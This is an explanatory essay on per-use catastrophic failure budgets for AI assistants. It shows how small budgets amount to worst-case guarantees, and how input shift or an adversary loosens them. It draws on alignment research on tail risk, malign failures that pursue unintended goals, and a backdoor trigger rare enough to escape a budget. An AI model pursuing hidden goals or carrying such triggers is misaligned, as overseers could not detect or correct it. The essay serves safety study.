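# When a very small failure probability amounts to a worst-case guarantee

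## What a per-use failure budget is and why it becomes so small

A general AI assistant takes in text from a person or another program and responds with text, computer code or actions. Suppose its developer promises at most one catastrophic failure in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) uses. In everyday speech that means "never", but strictly "never" is a stronger promise, because it means that no message anyone could send would cause a catastrophe. Whether the two promises really differ depends on how many different messages the assistant can receive and how likely each one is.

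Many proposals for making AI safe promise only that catastrophe is improbable. A developer trains, tests or monitors a system until the probability of catastrophe on each use falls below a chosen limit. This limit is the *per-use failure budget*, the largest probability of catastrophic failure that the developer or a regulator will allow on a single use. If people use a system a billion times a day, the budget is below one in a hundred trillion even when the developer or regulator tolerates a fairly high risk of catastrophe over the system's whole life.

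### Inputs, catastrophes and guarantees

The *input space* is the set of all inputs the system could receive, and N is the number of inputs in it. A valve controller that reads 20-bit commands has N = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, few enough for a computer to go through one by one. A general assistant with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) could receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of exactly 100 tokens, and real messages can be many thousands of tokens long.

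Some of these inputs come up every second and others almost never. The *input distribution*, D, gives the probability of each input. It depends on the setting, so the developer's tests have a different input distribution from the one produced by the people who later use the assistant.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a research agenda from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, gives a workable definition of "catastrophic". Its example is an engineering assistant M that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A behaviour is catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as suggesting a step that creates a doomsday device, and an input is catastrophic if it leads to such behaviour. A *catastrophe detector* C labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The per-use failure probability, ε, is the probability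 that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D.

This makes the problem precise, but it relies on the large assumption that we can build a detector, C, that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful assistant would almost never trigger. The Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build one. Any figure for ε counts only what C flags, so it leaves out any catastrophe that C misses.

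The detector also has to judge what the system did, not just the outcome. Shah (2019) explained why in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, a digest of alignment research. Suppose the environment can do anything computable and the detector judges only outcomes. Then for every outcome it would label catastrophic, some environment produces that outcome whatever the system does, so no system can be safe. Either the environment must be limited or the detector must judge the system's action. For the valve controller, opening a line under pressure counts as a failure, but an earthquake breaking the line does not.

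With these terms, two kinds of promise come apart:

- An *average-case guarantee* concerns performance averaged over an input distribution. The version that matters for catastrophes is ε ≤ some small number, for inputs from D.
- A *worst-case guarantee* is the promise that no allowed input leads to catastrophic failure: C(M(x)) = 0 for every allowed x.

D does not appear in the second formula, so a worst-case guarantee holds however the inputs people send change, as long as they stay within the allowed set. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post on training models to behave acceptably, points out that an average-case guarantee no longer holds once the inputs in deployment have a different distribution from those in training.

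A request that looks safe on one try can still carry a small probability of failure, because assistants usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same request harmlessly one time and harmfully the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without trying to bypass their training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always taking the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These are small models, an automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and harmful here is a long way from catastrophic.

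We can count the random numbers that the system draws as part of its input. Each combination of message and random numbers then either fails or does not, and ε averages over both. Researchers sometimes avoid this randomness. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models that always pick the top-scoring token, so the message alone determines the output.

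### From a lifetime target to a per-use budget

Nobody deciding whether to deploy an assistant cares much about a single use as such. They care whether a catastrophe ever happens. The *lifetime target* is the largest acceptable probability of at least one catastrophe over the whole deployment. Write δ for this target and T for the number of uses. If each use fails with probability at most ε, then

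Pr[at least one failure] ≤ ε + ε + … + ε = Tε.

The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. (Mathematicians call this the union bound.) Nothing in it depends on how one use relates to another. It holds even if one flaw affects every copy of the system at once, though in that case the failures come in clusters and the bound can be very loose. To meet the lifetime target it is enough to have Tε ≤ δ, so the per-use budget is

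ε = δ / T.

If uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in T uses is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, since all T go well with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. This is almost the same as Tε while Tε is small, but Tε overstates it noticeably as Tε approaches 1. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and approximate 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ by Tε = 1. One is the average number of harmful outputs a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, since some days have none and others have two or three. Over a week, the chance of at least one passes 99.9%.

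The general assistant, with a billion uses a day for three years, has T = 10⁹ × 365 × 3, or about 1.1 trillion uses. If the lifetime target is, for example, 1%, the budget is 0.01 / (1.095 × 10¹²), or about 9 in 10¹⁵ per use. The exact formula for independent uses gives a budget only half a percent larger, so simple division is accurate enough for targets of this size.

The same deployment looks like this at other failure probabilities:

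| Per-use failure probability | Expected failures in three years | Chance of at least one, if uses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 1,095 | practically certain |
| 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) | 1.1 | 67% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.11 | 10% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a quadrillion) | 0.0011 | 0.11% |

So a promise of one failure in a quadrillion uses is not absurdly strict. It is about nine times stricter than a 1% lifetime target requires. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in a billion, which would be excellent for most products, would cause an average of one catastrophe a day.

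A billion uses a day is a realistic figure. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI has since announced more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.5 billion messages a day, a 1% target over three years allows a failure probability of less than 4 in 10¹⁵ per message.

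The budget also depends on what counts as a use. An assistant that works as an agent may call its underlying model a hundred times to carry out one request. If the budget applies to each call, T is a hundred times larger and the budget a hundred times smaller, about 9 in 10¹⁷ in the example. If it applies to each request, the original figure stands, but the test has to cover whole requests. Either choice is fine, as long as failures measured per request aren't compared with a budget set per call.

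Research on rare failures works with much larger probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also start from the observation that large-scale use makes improbable events eventually certain. They test their methods on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which they already consider too rare for plain random sampling. The assistant's budget is 100,000 times smaller than the lowest of these probabilities.

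The valve controller has a less strict budget. If it reads one command a second for three years, T is about 95 million, and a 1% lifetime target leaves roughly one in ten billion per command. But the controller has only about a million possible commands, so its budget is still far smaller than 1/N. The promise leaves room for a failing input only if the budget is at least as large as the probability of the least likely input.

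### Why a good average is not enough

Machine learning usually trains a model to do well on average, so an event with a probability of 9 in 10¹⁵ has practically no influence on the result. The chance that it appears even once in a billion random training examples is about one in 110,000. The Alignment Research Center's agenda starts from the problem that training for average performance can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events more or less uncontrolled.

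In *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, a February 2018 post that Shah's newsletter summarised, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough, because a powerful system that fails catastrophically may quickly do irreversible damage. In his view, the system must not fail too badly even on new kinds of input, or even with small probability. Christiano thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with ordinary machine learning might prove impossible.

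A later post, *Low stakes alignment*, spells out when an average would do. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much and only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. Bad behaviour then shows up in the data, developers retrain the system, and the damage in the meantime is small. The post puts this as a bound: over T decisions, the total shortfall compared with a well-aligned system should grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining catches up. (The proof covers only a simple class of learning problems. For neural networks Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar.)

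Over a trillion decisions, √T is a million. If k is 1 and one decision can cost at most a dollar, the total shortfall is on the order of a million dollars, or a millionth of a dollar per decision. If one decision can lose everything, the bound allows a loss a million times larger than that, so it rules nothing out. Retraining after a failure helps only if someone survives to do it. The budget therefore has to cover the first failure, and a good long-run rate is not enough.

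Low stakes per decision do not make a situation entirely safe, and Christiano does not claim that they do. Things can get worse through thousands of small steps that people do not understand. A per-use failure budget does not limit this kind of harm, because no single use is catastrophic on its own.

### Three routes, and an objection

Christiano's 2018 post separates two kinds of failure. In a *benign* failure, the system meets a novel situation, does not know what to do, and behaves erratically or serves an outside attacker, much like a computer with a security hole. In a *malign* failure, it keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. Christiano considered it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, and hoped for a worst-case guarantee only against malign ones. The distinction can blur. A system that guesses people's preferences slightly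 wrong and then searches hard for the plan that best satisfies that guess will work against them, even though the problem began as a simple mistake.

The distinction narrows what a guarantee might cover, but someone setting a budget still has to consider the same catastrophes. A valve controller can flood a plant with as much gas through confusion as through scheming.

The post proposes three ways to reach the goal. One is *adversarial training*, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the first fail catastrophically, and the first is trained on the inputs found. This search can miss failures. Christiano gives the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, so each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before. Because the world is far more complex than any training procedure, the model will fail there in ways the search never found.

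*Verification* is the search for a proof that no bad input exists. The simplest proof is to check every input. The 20-bit controller has only about a million, so a computer can check them all. The assistant has far too many to check one by one, so a proof has to cover vast numbers of inputs at once, and proofs about large neural networks are very hard. A proof also requires an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody has a formal definition of acceptable behaviour for a general assistant.

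*Transparency* means looking inside the model to find the conditions under which it would turn malign. Christiano is hopeful about this because the model gets its intelligence only from training on typical inputs. A malign failure has to use that intelligence, and therefore parts of the model that are active on ordinary data, where researchers can study them. The risk is that training away every failure developers can understand will leave only failures they can't understand.

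Shah doubted that any of these methods could meet the standard. Adversarial training might happen to remove every failure, but it seemed "very hard to knowably meet this standard", meaning to have a strong argument that no failure remains. Verification needs a specification, which seemed to rule it out. Transparency would improve safety without guaranteeing anything. In the comments under the post, Shah also worried that certifying the worst case might take orders of magnitude more queries to the model than training it did, and that the ratio would get worse as the environment grew more complex.

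Christiano replied that this need not hold if the property to certify is "easy". A property is easy if, for example, a model with random weights already has it, or if every model is close to one that does. Doing the assistant's job well takes nearly all of a model's capacity, but never taking a certain kind of drastic action may take very little. A developer can also leave a wide safety margin around such actions without losing much usefulness. Verification might then add little to the cost of training. Shah accepted that the cost was not a clear obstacle.

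That exchange removed one argument that worst-case guarantees are unreachable, but nobody in it named an easy property that would rule out catastrophe for a general assistant. In 2024, Wu and Hilton still concluded that stronger guarantees about worst-case performance would require new methods.

Anyone who has to set a per-use failure budget can make progress without settling that dispute if they take the steps in the right order. The first step is to find the threshold below which the budget leaves no room for even one failing input, because a budget below it requires a worst-case guarantee, whether or not its author intended one. The second is to allow for the difference between tested inputs and real ones, including inputs that an opponent picks. The third is to work out what tests, proofs and monitors can establish at such small probabilities. Setting the target comes last, because developers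 can't show they have met a target that no evidence could confirm, and regulators can't check it.

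## When a small failure probability means that no input may fail

Suppose the valve controller is deterministic, so that the same command always produces the same action, and suppose its N possible commands are all equally likely. Each command then leads to catastrophe either every time or never. If k of the N commands do, the failure probability is

ε = k / N.

Because k is a whole number, ε = k/N can't lie between 0 and 1/N. The developer promises that ε ≤ b, where b is the per-use failure budget. If b is less than 1/N, then k/N is also less than 1/N, so k must be 0. The promise about the average failure rate therefore guarantees that no command fails.

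The inequality has to be strict. At b = 1/N exactly, the controller may still fail on one command.

For the 20-bit controller, 1/N is 1/1,048,576, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The 1% lifetime target gave a budget of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per command, which is about 9,000 times smaller. A developer who promises to stay within that budget has therefore promised that no command is catastrophic. At one command a second, each command comes up about 90 times in three years, so one bad command would cause about 90 catastrophes. In general, since b = δ/T, the condition b < 1/N is the same as T/N > δ. The budget therefore rules out any failing input when the average number of appearances per input, T/N, exceeds the lifetime target, δ.

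In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses the same counting step to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI. Yao considers a system that reads m bits, so N = 2ᵐ, and notes that a single failing input already means an error rate of at least 1/2ᵐ. Checking that the error rate is within any smaller tolerance therefore means checking that no input fails. To show how hard this can be, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a system that fails exactly on the assignments that make the formula false. The system is safe if and only if the formula is always true, and no known method can decide this quickly for every formula.

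The counting is right, but it doesn't support Yao's claim that verification stays this hard for any small positive tolerance. When the tolerance is well above 1/2ᵐ, enough random tests will distinguish a system with no failures from one whose failure probability exceeds the tolerance. The hardness also concerns the worst formulas of a given size. A 20-bit controller can be verified by checking all of its roughly one million inputs, whatever the formula.

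Whether the guarantee is worst-case depends on what counts as one input. Suppose the controller remembers the previous command, and its action can depend on both that command and the current one. An input is then a pair of commands, and there are 2⁴⁰ pairs, about 1.1 trillion. If all pairs are equally likely, 1/N drops to 9 × 10⁻¹³, which is below the budget. Up to 116 pairs can then fail without breaking the same promise, so the guarantee is average-case again.

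### Inputs that are not equally likely

Real inputs hardly ever have equal probabilities, and then 1/N is the wrong threshold. (Yao defines the error rate for any distribution over inputs, but the figure 1/2ᵐ holds only for the uniform one.) Take a small controller with four commands:

| Command | Probability |
|---|---|
| hold | 0.7 |
| open | 0.2 |
| close | 0.0999 |
| vent | 0.0001 |

Here 1/N is 0.25. A budget of 0.15 is below that, so the rule for equally likely inputs would forbid any failure. Yet a controller that floods the plant every time it reads "close" has a failure probability of 0.0999, which is within the budget. It could fail on "vent" as well and still come to only 0.1. The failures that each budget permits are:

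| Budget | Sets of commands that may fail |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | open; close; vent; open and vent; close and vent |
| 0.15 | close; vent; close and vent |
| 0.05 | vent |
| 0.00005 | none |

The correct threshold is the smallest input probability, pₘᵢₙ, which is 0.0001 here. If any input fails, ε is at least that input's probability, and so at least pₘᵢₙ. A budget below pₘᵢₙ therefore rules out every failure, while a budget of pₘᵢₙ or more still allows a system to fail on the least likely input.

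The smallest input probability is at most 1/N, because otherwise the N probabilities would add up to more than 1. It equals 1/N only when all inputs are equally likely, so any unevenness lowers the threshold. A budget below 1/N is therefore necessary for a worst-case guarantee but not sufficient in general.

This matters for the 20-bit controller too. Suppose its emergency shutdown code makes up one command in a trillion. The chance that the code appears in three years is then about one in 10,000, and it could fail every time without exceeding the budget of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The promise was a worst-case guarantee when all commands were equally likely, but with realistic probabilities it may no longer cover the command that operators need most in an accident. A simple remedy for a controller this small is to check all million commands, regardless of their probabilities.

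Inputs with probability zero are a separate problem. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* notes that the worst case over a distribution excludes only inputs outside its support, which have no chance of occurring. Failures on these inputs add nothing to ε, so no limit on ε, however small, rules them out. If people later start sending such inputs, the guarantee does not cover them.

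The rule also does not hold if input length is unlimited. Infinitely many inputs would then share a total probability of 1, so for any positive budget some possible input would be less likely than the budget, and no positive budget could be a worst-case guarantee. A general assistant has a threshold only because its developer limits how much text it can read.

### Which inputs a budget protects

A budget b above the threshold still gives a worst-case guarantee for part of the input space. If a deterministic system fails on input x, ε is at least p(x), the probability of x. If ε ≤ b, the system therefore cannot fail on any input more likely than b.

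Fewer than 1/b inputs can have a probability above b, because the probabilities of 1/b or more such inputs would add up to more than 1. In the four-command example, a budget of 0.15 protects "hold" and "open".

With b = δ/T, the protected inputs are those whose expected number of appearances over the whole deployment, T × p(x), is more than δ. A 1% lifetime target therefore protects every input with an expected count above 0.01. For the general assistant with 1.1 trillion uses, the budget of about 9 in 10¹⁵ protects greetings, popular questions and anything else that many people type word for word. It also protects many messages that will probably never come up, but it cannot protect more than about 110 trillion messages individually.

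The budget also restricts groups of rare messages. All failing inputs together can have a probability of at most b, so a group more likely than b cannot fail as a whole. Suppose one odd word acts as a trigger, so that every message containing it leads to catastrophe. Each of these messages may be so rare that the budget would allow it to fail on its own. But if one message in a billion contains the word, the group's probability is 10⁻⁹, about 110,000 times the budget, so the promise rules out the trigger. A trigger fits within the budget only if the messages that set it off have a combined probability below 9 in 10¹⁵. A long password that an attacker planted during training could easily be that rare.

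### The two input spaces compared

A rough count shows how far the assistant is from the threshold. With a fairly small vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens.

| | Valve controller | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs, N | 2²⁰ ≈ 10⁶ | 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ |
| 1/N | about 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹ |
| Budget for a 1% target over three years | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
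| Failing inputs the budget permits, if all are equally likely | 0 | about 10⁴⁶⁸⁵ |

If all prompts are equally likely, the assistant could fail on every prompt that begins with three particular tokens and stay just within the budget, because those prompts have a total probability of 1/50,000³, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Failing on every prompt that begins with two particular tokens would exceed the budget, because their total probability is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

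Real prompts are very far from equally likely, so the smallest input probability is even lower. A 1% lifetime target would require a budget of 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹ only if the assistant were used about 10⁴⁶⁹⁷ times, and nobody will ever set such a budget for that reason. For a general assistant, then, counting alone will not turn a realistic failure probability into a worst-case guarantee over the whole input space.

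For equally likely inputs, the crossover is at N = T/δ. For a system that people use as often as this assistant, that is 110 trillion inputs, or between 46 and 47 bits. A system that reads a 46-bit code a billion times a day for three years could meet the 1% target only if no input failed. A system that reads a paragraph could meet it even if some inputs failed.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, the researcher Jacob Hilton gives a different reason to care about tiny probabilities, which is that they can rise a lot when the inputs change. He says the underlying concern is therefore worst-case behaviour. This reason applies to the assistant even though its budget is thousands of orders of magnitude above 1/N.

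### Averaging over the worst cases

Investors use a family of measures that runs from the average case to the worst case, and it reaches the worst case at a similar threshold. For a fraction a, such as 5%, *value at risk* is the smallest amount that losses exceed with probability at most a. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction a of cases. CVaR is the ordinary average when a = 1 and moves towards the worst case as a shrinks. The comment under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes a similar middle ground in computing, where engineers measure the response time at a given percentile.

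Suppose there are 100 equally likely losses. CVaR at 5% is the average of the five largest, and at 1% it is the largest loss. At 0.5% it covers only half of the case with the largest loss, so it still equals that loss. With n equally likely cases, CVaR at level a equals the maximum loss whenever a is at most 1/n.

A proof needs a definition that can split a case in this way. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the measure to losses that take separate values, which are common because financial models often use scenarios and finite samples. *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario based value at risk* gives a formula that covers them. Write L for the loss, V for value at risk, and S for the sum of all losses of at least V, each multiplied by its probability. Then

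CVaR = (S − V × (Pr[L ≥ V] − a)) / a.

The subtraction removes just enough borderline cases to leave a fraction a. If a is below 1/n, the share of cases with a loss above V must be zero, because it is a multiple of 1/n and at most a. V is therefore the largest loss. If j cases tie for it, S = jV/n and Pr[L ≥ V] = j/n, so the formula reduces to aV/a = V.

When a is exactly 1/n, value at risk falls to the second-largest loss if only one case has the largest loss. CVaR still equals the largest loss, because the formula gives full weight to that one case.

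Unequal probabilities require the same correction as before. Suppose "vent", which has a probability of 0.0001, causes a loss of 100 in the four-command controller and the other commands cause none. CVaR at 15% is 0.0001 × 100 / 0.15, or about 0.07, even though 15% is below 1/4. CVaR reaches 100 only when a is at most 0.0001. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, CVaR is ε/a, up to a maximum of 1. A regulator who asks for good average performance over the "worst 1% of cases" is therefore still asking for an average-case guarantee, unless every possible case has a probability of at least 1%.

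### Systems that make random choices

When an assistant chooses its words partly at random, each input x has its own failure probability, q(x), over those choices. Angell and colleagues, who estimated it for single requests, criticise safety tests that search for harmful inputs but disregard the randomness of the answers. The overall failure probability is an average of the q(x), weighted by how likely each input is:

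ε = Σ p(x) q(x).

With N equally likely inputs, ε is the sum of all the q(x) divided by N. If ε is below 1/N, that sum is below 1, so no q(x) can equal 1. For any particular input, this shows only that failure is not certain. A controller that fails 90% of the time on one command and never on the others has ε = 0.9/N, which is below the threshold.

A developer who wants q(x) ≤ d for every input has to set a budget of pₘᵢₙ × d, where pₘᵢₙ is the smallest input probability. If some input had q(x) above d, it alone would contribute p(x) q(x) to ε, which is more than pₘᵢₙ × d, so the system would exceed the budget. Any looser budget would let the least likely input fail with a probability slightly above d.

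If the controller's commands are equally likely and each may fail at most once in a million tries, the budget is 10⁻⁶ × 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻¹². This is about 110 times stricter than the 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ required by the 1% lifetime target, which still limits each command to about one failure in 9,000 tries.

The same reasoning shows that q(x) is at most b/p(x) for each input x. For a message that makes up one in a million of the assistant's uses, the budget of 9 in 10¹⁵ keeps the chance of catastrophe on that message below about one in a hundred million. For a message less likely than the budget, b/p(x) is more than 1, so the limit doesn't restrict q(x).

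If the random numbers count as part of the input, the controller is deterministic again, but the threshold is much lower. If the controller draws a 64-bit random number with each 20-bit command, there are 2⁸⁴ combinations. If these are all equally likely, the budget must be below about 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to guarantee that none of them fails.

### One seed that works for every input

A random system can yield a worst-case guarantee in another way. Its *seed* is the string of random numbers it uses. If, for each of the N inputs, a randomly drawn seed causes failure with probability below 1/N, then at least one seed works for all inputs.

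The proof uses the union bound. Draw one seed at random and ask for the probability that it fails on at least one input. This is at most the sum of the probabilities that it fails on each:

Pr[the seed fails on some input] ≤ Σ q(x) < N × 1/N = 1.

So the probability that a random seed fails on no input is above zero, which means such a seed must exist. If the developer always uses that seed, the random system becomes a deterministic one with no failing input. The argument doesn't depend on the input distribution.

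The order of "for all" and "there exists" is important here. "For every input there exists a seed that works" is a weak statement, true whenever no input fails with certainty, and the right seed may differ from one input to the next. "There exists a seed that works for every input" is much stronger. Three commands and three equally likely seeds show the gap:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
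| Hold | fails | works | works |
| Open | works | fails | works |
| Close | works | works | fails |

Each command has two seeds that work, but no seed works for all three commands. Each command fails with probability 1/3, which is 1/N, so the condition "below 1/N" cannot be relaxed to "at most 1/N". With a fourth seed that works for all three commands, each command would fail with probability 1/4, which is below 1/N.

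The strong statement also follows from the counting result. Shaltiel (2010), in *Weak derandomization of weak algorithms*, describes an averaging argument. If a randomised algorithm is right with probability at least 1 − ρ on every input, then some fixed seed is right on at least a share 1 − ρ of the inputs. Otherwise every seed would fail on a share of more than ρ, and the average over seeds would also exceed ρ, which contradicts the assumption. If ρ is below 1/N, where N is the number of inputs, the share on which the fixed seed fails is smaller than 1/N. That share is a multiple of 1/N, so it must be zero.

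The union bound needs only that the q(x) add up to less than 1. They do if the budget ε for the average failure probability is below the smallest input probability pₘᵢₙ, which is 1/N for N equally likely inputs. With such a budget, no input fails in a deterministic system. In a random system, some inputs may still fail under most seeds, but there is at least one seed under which none do.

This argument is the core of *Adleman's theorem*. By this theorem, if a fast randomised algorithm answers a yes-or-no problem correctly with probability at least 2/3 on each input, then a fast deterministic algorithm can answer all 2ⁿ inputs of length n correctly, given a fixed string of bits that depends only on n. Leonard Adleman proved a version in 1978 for algorithms that can err in only one direction, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended it to algorithms that can err in both. The textbook chapter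 *Modeling randomized computation* includes a proof.

An error probability of 1/3 is far above 1/2ⁿ, so the proof first has to lower it. The new algorithm runs the old one 48n times with fresh random numbers and takes a majority vote. The chance that the majority is wrong is at most e⁻ⁿ, where e is about 2.718. The sum of these chances over all 2ⁿ inputs is at most (2/e)ⁿ, which is below 1. For 20-bit inputs, the algorithm makes 960 runs and the sum is at most about 0.2%, so at least 99.8% of the seeds for those runs give the right answer on all of the roughly one million inputs.

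The majority vote works only because most seeds already succeed on each input. It also requires a single right answer, which many requests to a general assistant do not have.

The Miller–Rabin primality test is a real example. It checks whether a number is prime using a randomly chosen value, and for any composite number at least three out of four values show that it isn't prime. After 17 independent choices, the test misses a composite number with probability at most 4⁻¹⁷, which is below 2⁻³². By the union bound, some fixed choice of random numbers for the 17 rounds gives the right answer for every 32-bit number. In fact, the three values 2, 7 and 61 are enough.

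### Knowing that a good seed exists does not find it

The union bound proves that a good seed exists without identifying one. Mathematicians found the three values for the prime test by separate work.

The difficulty of finding a good seed depends on how far the failure probabilities lie below 1/N. If each input fails with probability at most 1/(100N), at least 99% of seeds work for all inputs, so a random draw will very probably produce a good one. If the probabilities are only just below 1/N, good seeds may be extremely rare. To confirm that a particular seed is good, a developer with no other information must test it on every input. That takes about a million runs for the controller, which is easy, but 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ for the assistant.

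The condition is also much stronger for the assistant than it looks. With R equally likely seeds, each q(x) is a multiple of 1/R. If R is no larger than N, a value below 1/N is also below 1/R and must be zero, so no seed fails on any input. Seeds must be longer than about 15,600 bits to outnumber the possible 1,000-token prompts. If a 64-bit seed determines all of the assistant's random choices, then showing that the assistant fails on each prompt with probability below 1/N also shows that it never fails, so there is no need to pick a seed.

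Fixing the seed changes the task from bounding a random system's behaviour on each input to checking a deterministic system on every input, but it doesn't make such a proof any easier.

### Algorithms that almost never err

*Derandomisation* is the removal of random choices from an algorithm. Vadhan (2012), in *Pseudorandomness*, surveys the wider theory of using little or no randomness to produce objects that look random. Goldreich and Wigderson (2016), in *On Derandomizing Algorithms that Err Extremely Rarely*, asked whether derandomisation is easier, as one might expect, when only very few seeds are bad.

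The rare bad cases in their question are seeds, not messages from users. Fix one input to the algorithm, and suppose at most B of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit seeds give a wrong result. A seed picked at random is almost always good, but the task is to find a good one quickly, without using randomness and without ever failing.

Trying B + 1 different seeds always works, since at most B can be bad. This is fast when B is small, but B can be large even when bad seeds are very rare. For example, if 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible seeds are bad, a random seed is bad with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰, but no computer could try 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 seeds.

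Goldreich and Wigderson found that the answer depends on how complicated the algorithm is. They treated it as a circuit that reads the seed and outputs 1 if the seed is good:

- For circuits of fixed depth and moderate size, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, rarity helps. Whenever the number of bad seeds is below 2 to the power nᶜ, for some fixed c less than 1, a fast deterministic method writes down one list of seeds that serves every such circuit. At least two thirds of the list is good each time, so a majority vote over the list is always right.
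- If the circuits may also contain parity gates, which test whether the number of ones is odd, rarity of this degree does not help. A fast method for this case would also solve the ordinary problem, in which up to half of all seeds may be bad.

The difference arises because circuits with parity gates can make their own errors rare. They can turn one long seed into many shorter ones so that very few long seeds produce mostly bad short ones. Any such circuit with frequent errors then has a counterpart with extremely rare errors, so a method that works for circuits with extremely rare errors also handles those with frequent errors.

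For algorithms that use very little memory, Goldreich and Wigderson give a short argument for moderately large B. Suppose at most B = 2ᵏ seeds are bad. Set every bit of the seed to zero except the first k + 2. That leaves 2ᵏ⁺² = 4B possible seeds, of which at most B are bad, so the algorithm now errs with probability at most 1/4 but needs far fewer random bits. A known generator can then remove the remaining randomness. (Mike Saks had proved a stronger result in the 1990s, for up to 2ᶜⁿ bad seeds with any fixed c below 1, but never published it.)

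An algorithm that rarely errs can thus lead to a concrete deterministic algorithm that is right on every input, which is more than Adleman's theorem provides. But the proof relies on the original algorithm's structure as well as its small error probability. In 2016, Goldreich and Wigderson left open how far this extends to general circuits, including whether a fast method for handling a modest number of bad seeds would settle other hard questions about what circuits can compute.

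Their paper also contains a case in which structure raises the threshold. It concerns polynomials in n variables, where the variables and the polynomial take the values 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A failure is an input on which the polynomial equals 0. If a polynomial of degree d fails on less than a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of its inputs, it fails on none of them. For degree 3, any failure rate below 1/8 therefore means there are no failures, however many inputs there are.

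The proof uses a polynomial that is 1 on failing inputs and 0 elsewhere, which also has degree d. The value of one variable splits the inputs into two halves. If both halves contain failures, the same argument applies to each half. If only one does, the polynomial has a factor that depends on that variable alone. The other factor has degree at most d − 1, so failures fill at least 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ of that half, which is 2⁻ᵈ of the whole.

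Every yes-or-no property of n bits corresponds to a polynomial of degree at most n. When d = n, the threshold is 2⁻ⁿ, or 1/N, the same as from simple counting. A failure on exactly one 20-bit command has degree 20, so using the degree does not improve on counting for that kind of rare trigger. But if an engineer could show that a controller's failures follow a polynomial of degree 3, a failure rate below 12.5% over equally likely commands would guarantee that no command fails.

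## What changes when inputs shift or an opponent chooses them

The general assistant can fail on a vast number of prompts and stay within its failure budget only if real inputs follow the distribution the developer tested. If they don't, a prompt that almost never came up in testing may come up every day, and the assistant may have to succeed on every prompt to meet even a budget far above 1/N.

### The density-ratio bound

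Write p(x) for the probability of input x in testing and p′(x) for its probability in real use. The *density ratio*, K, is the largest value of p′(x)/p(x), that is, the largest factor by which any input is more likely in use than in testing. So p′(x) ≤ K p(x) for every x. For a deterministic system, adding this up over all the inputs that fail gives

Pr[failure in use] = Σ p′(x) ≤ K Σ p(x) = K × Pr[failure in testing].

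Suppose the failure probability in testing is 10⁻⁹ and no input is more than K = 10⁶ times likelier in use than in testing. The failure probability in use is then at most 10⁻³. It reaches that limit only if every failing input is a million times likelier in use. That would be bad luck, but a developer who doesn't know which inputs fail can't rule it out. At a billion uses a day, a failure probability of 10⁻³ would mean an average of a million catastrophes a day.

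To stay within a budget b in use, the developer therefore has to show a failure probability of at most b/K in testing:

| Density ratio K | Most failures in use, if testing gives 10⁻⁹ | Test result needed for 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10³ | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 10⁹ | no limit | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ |

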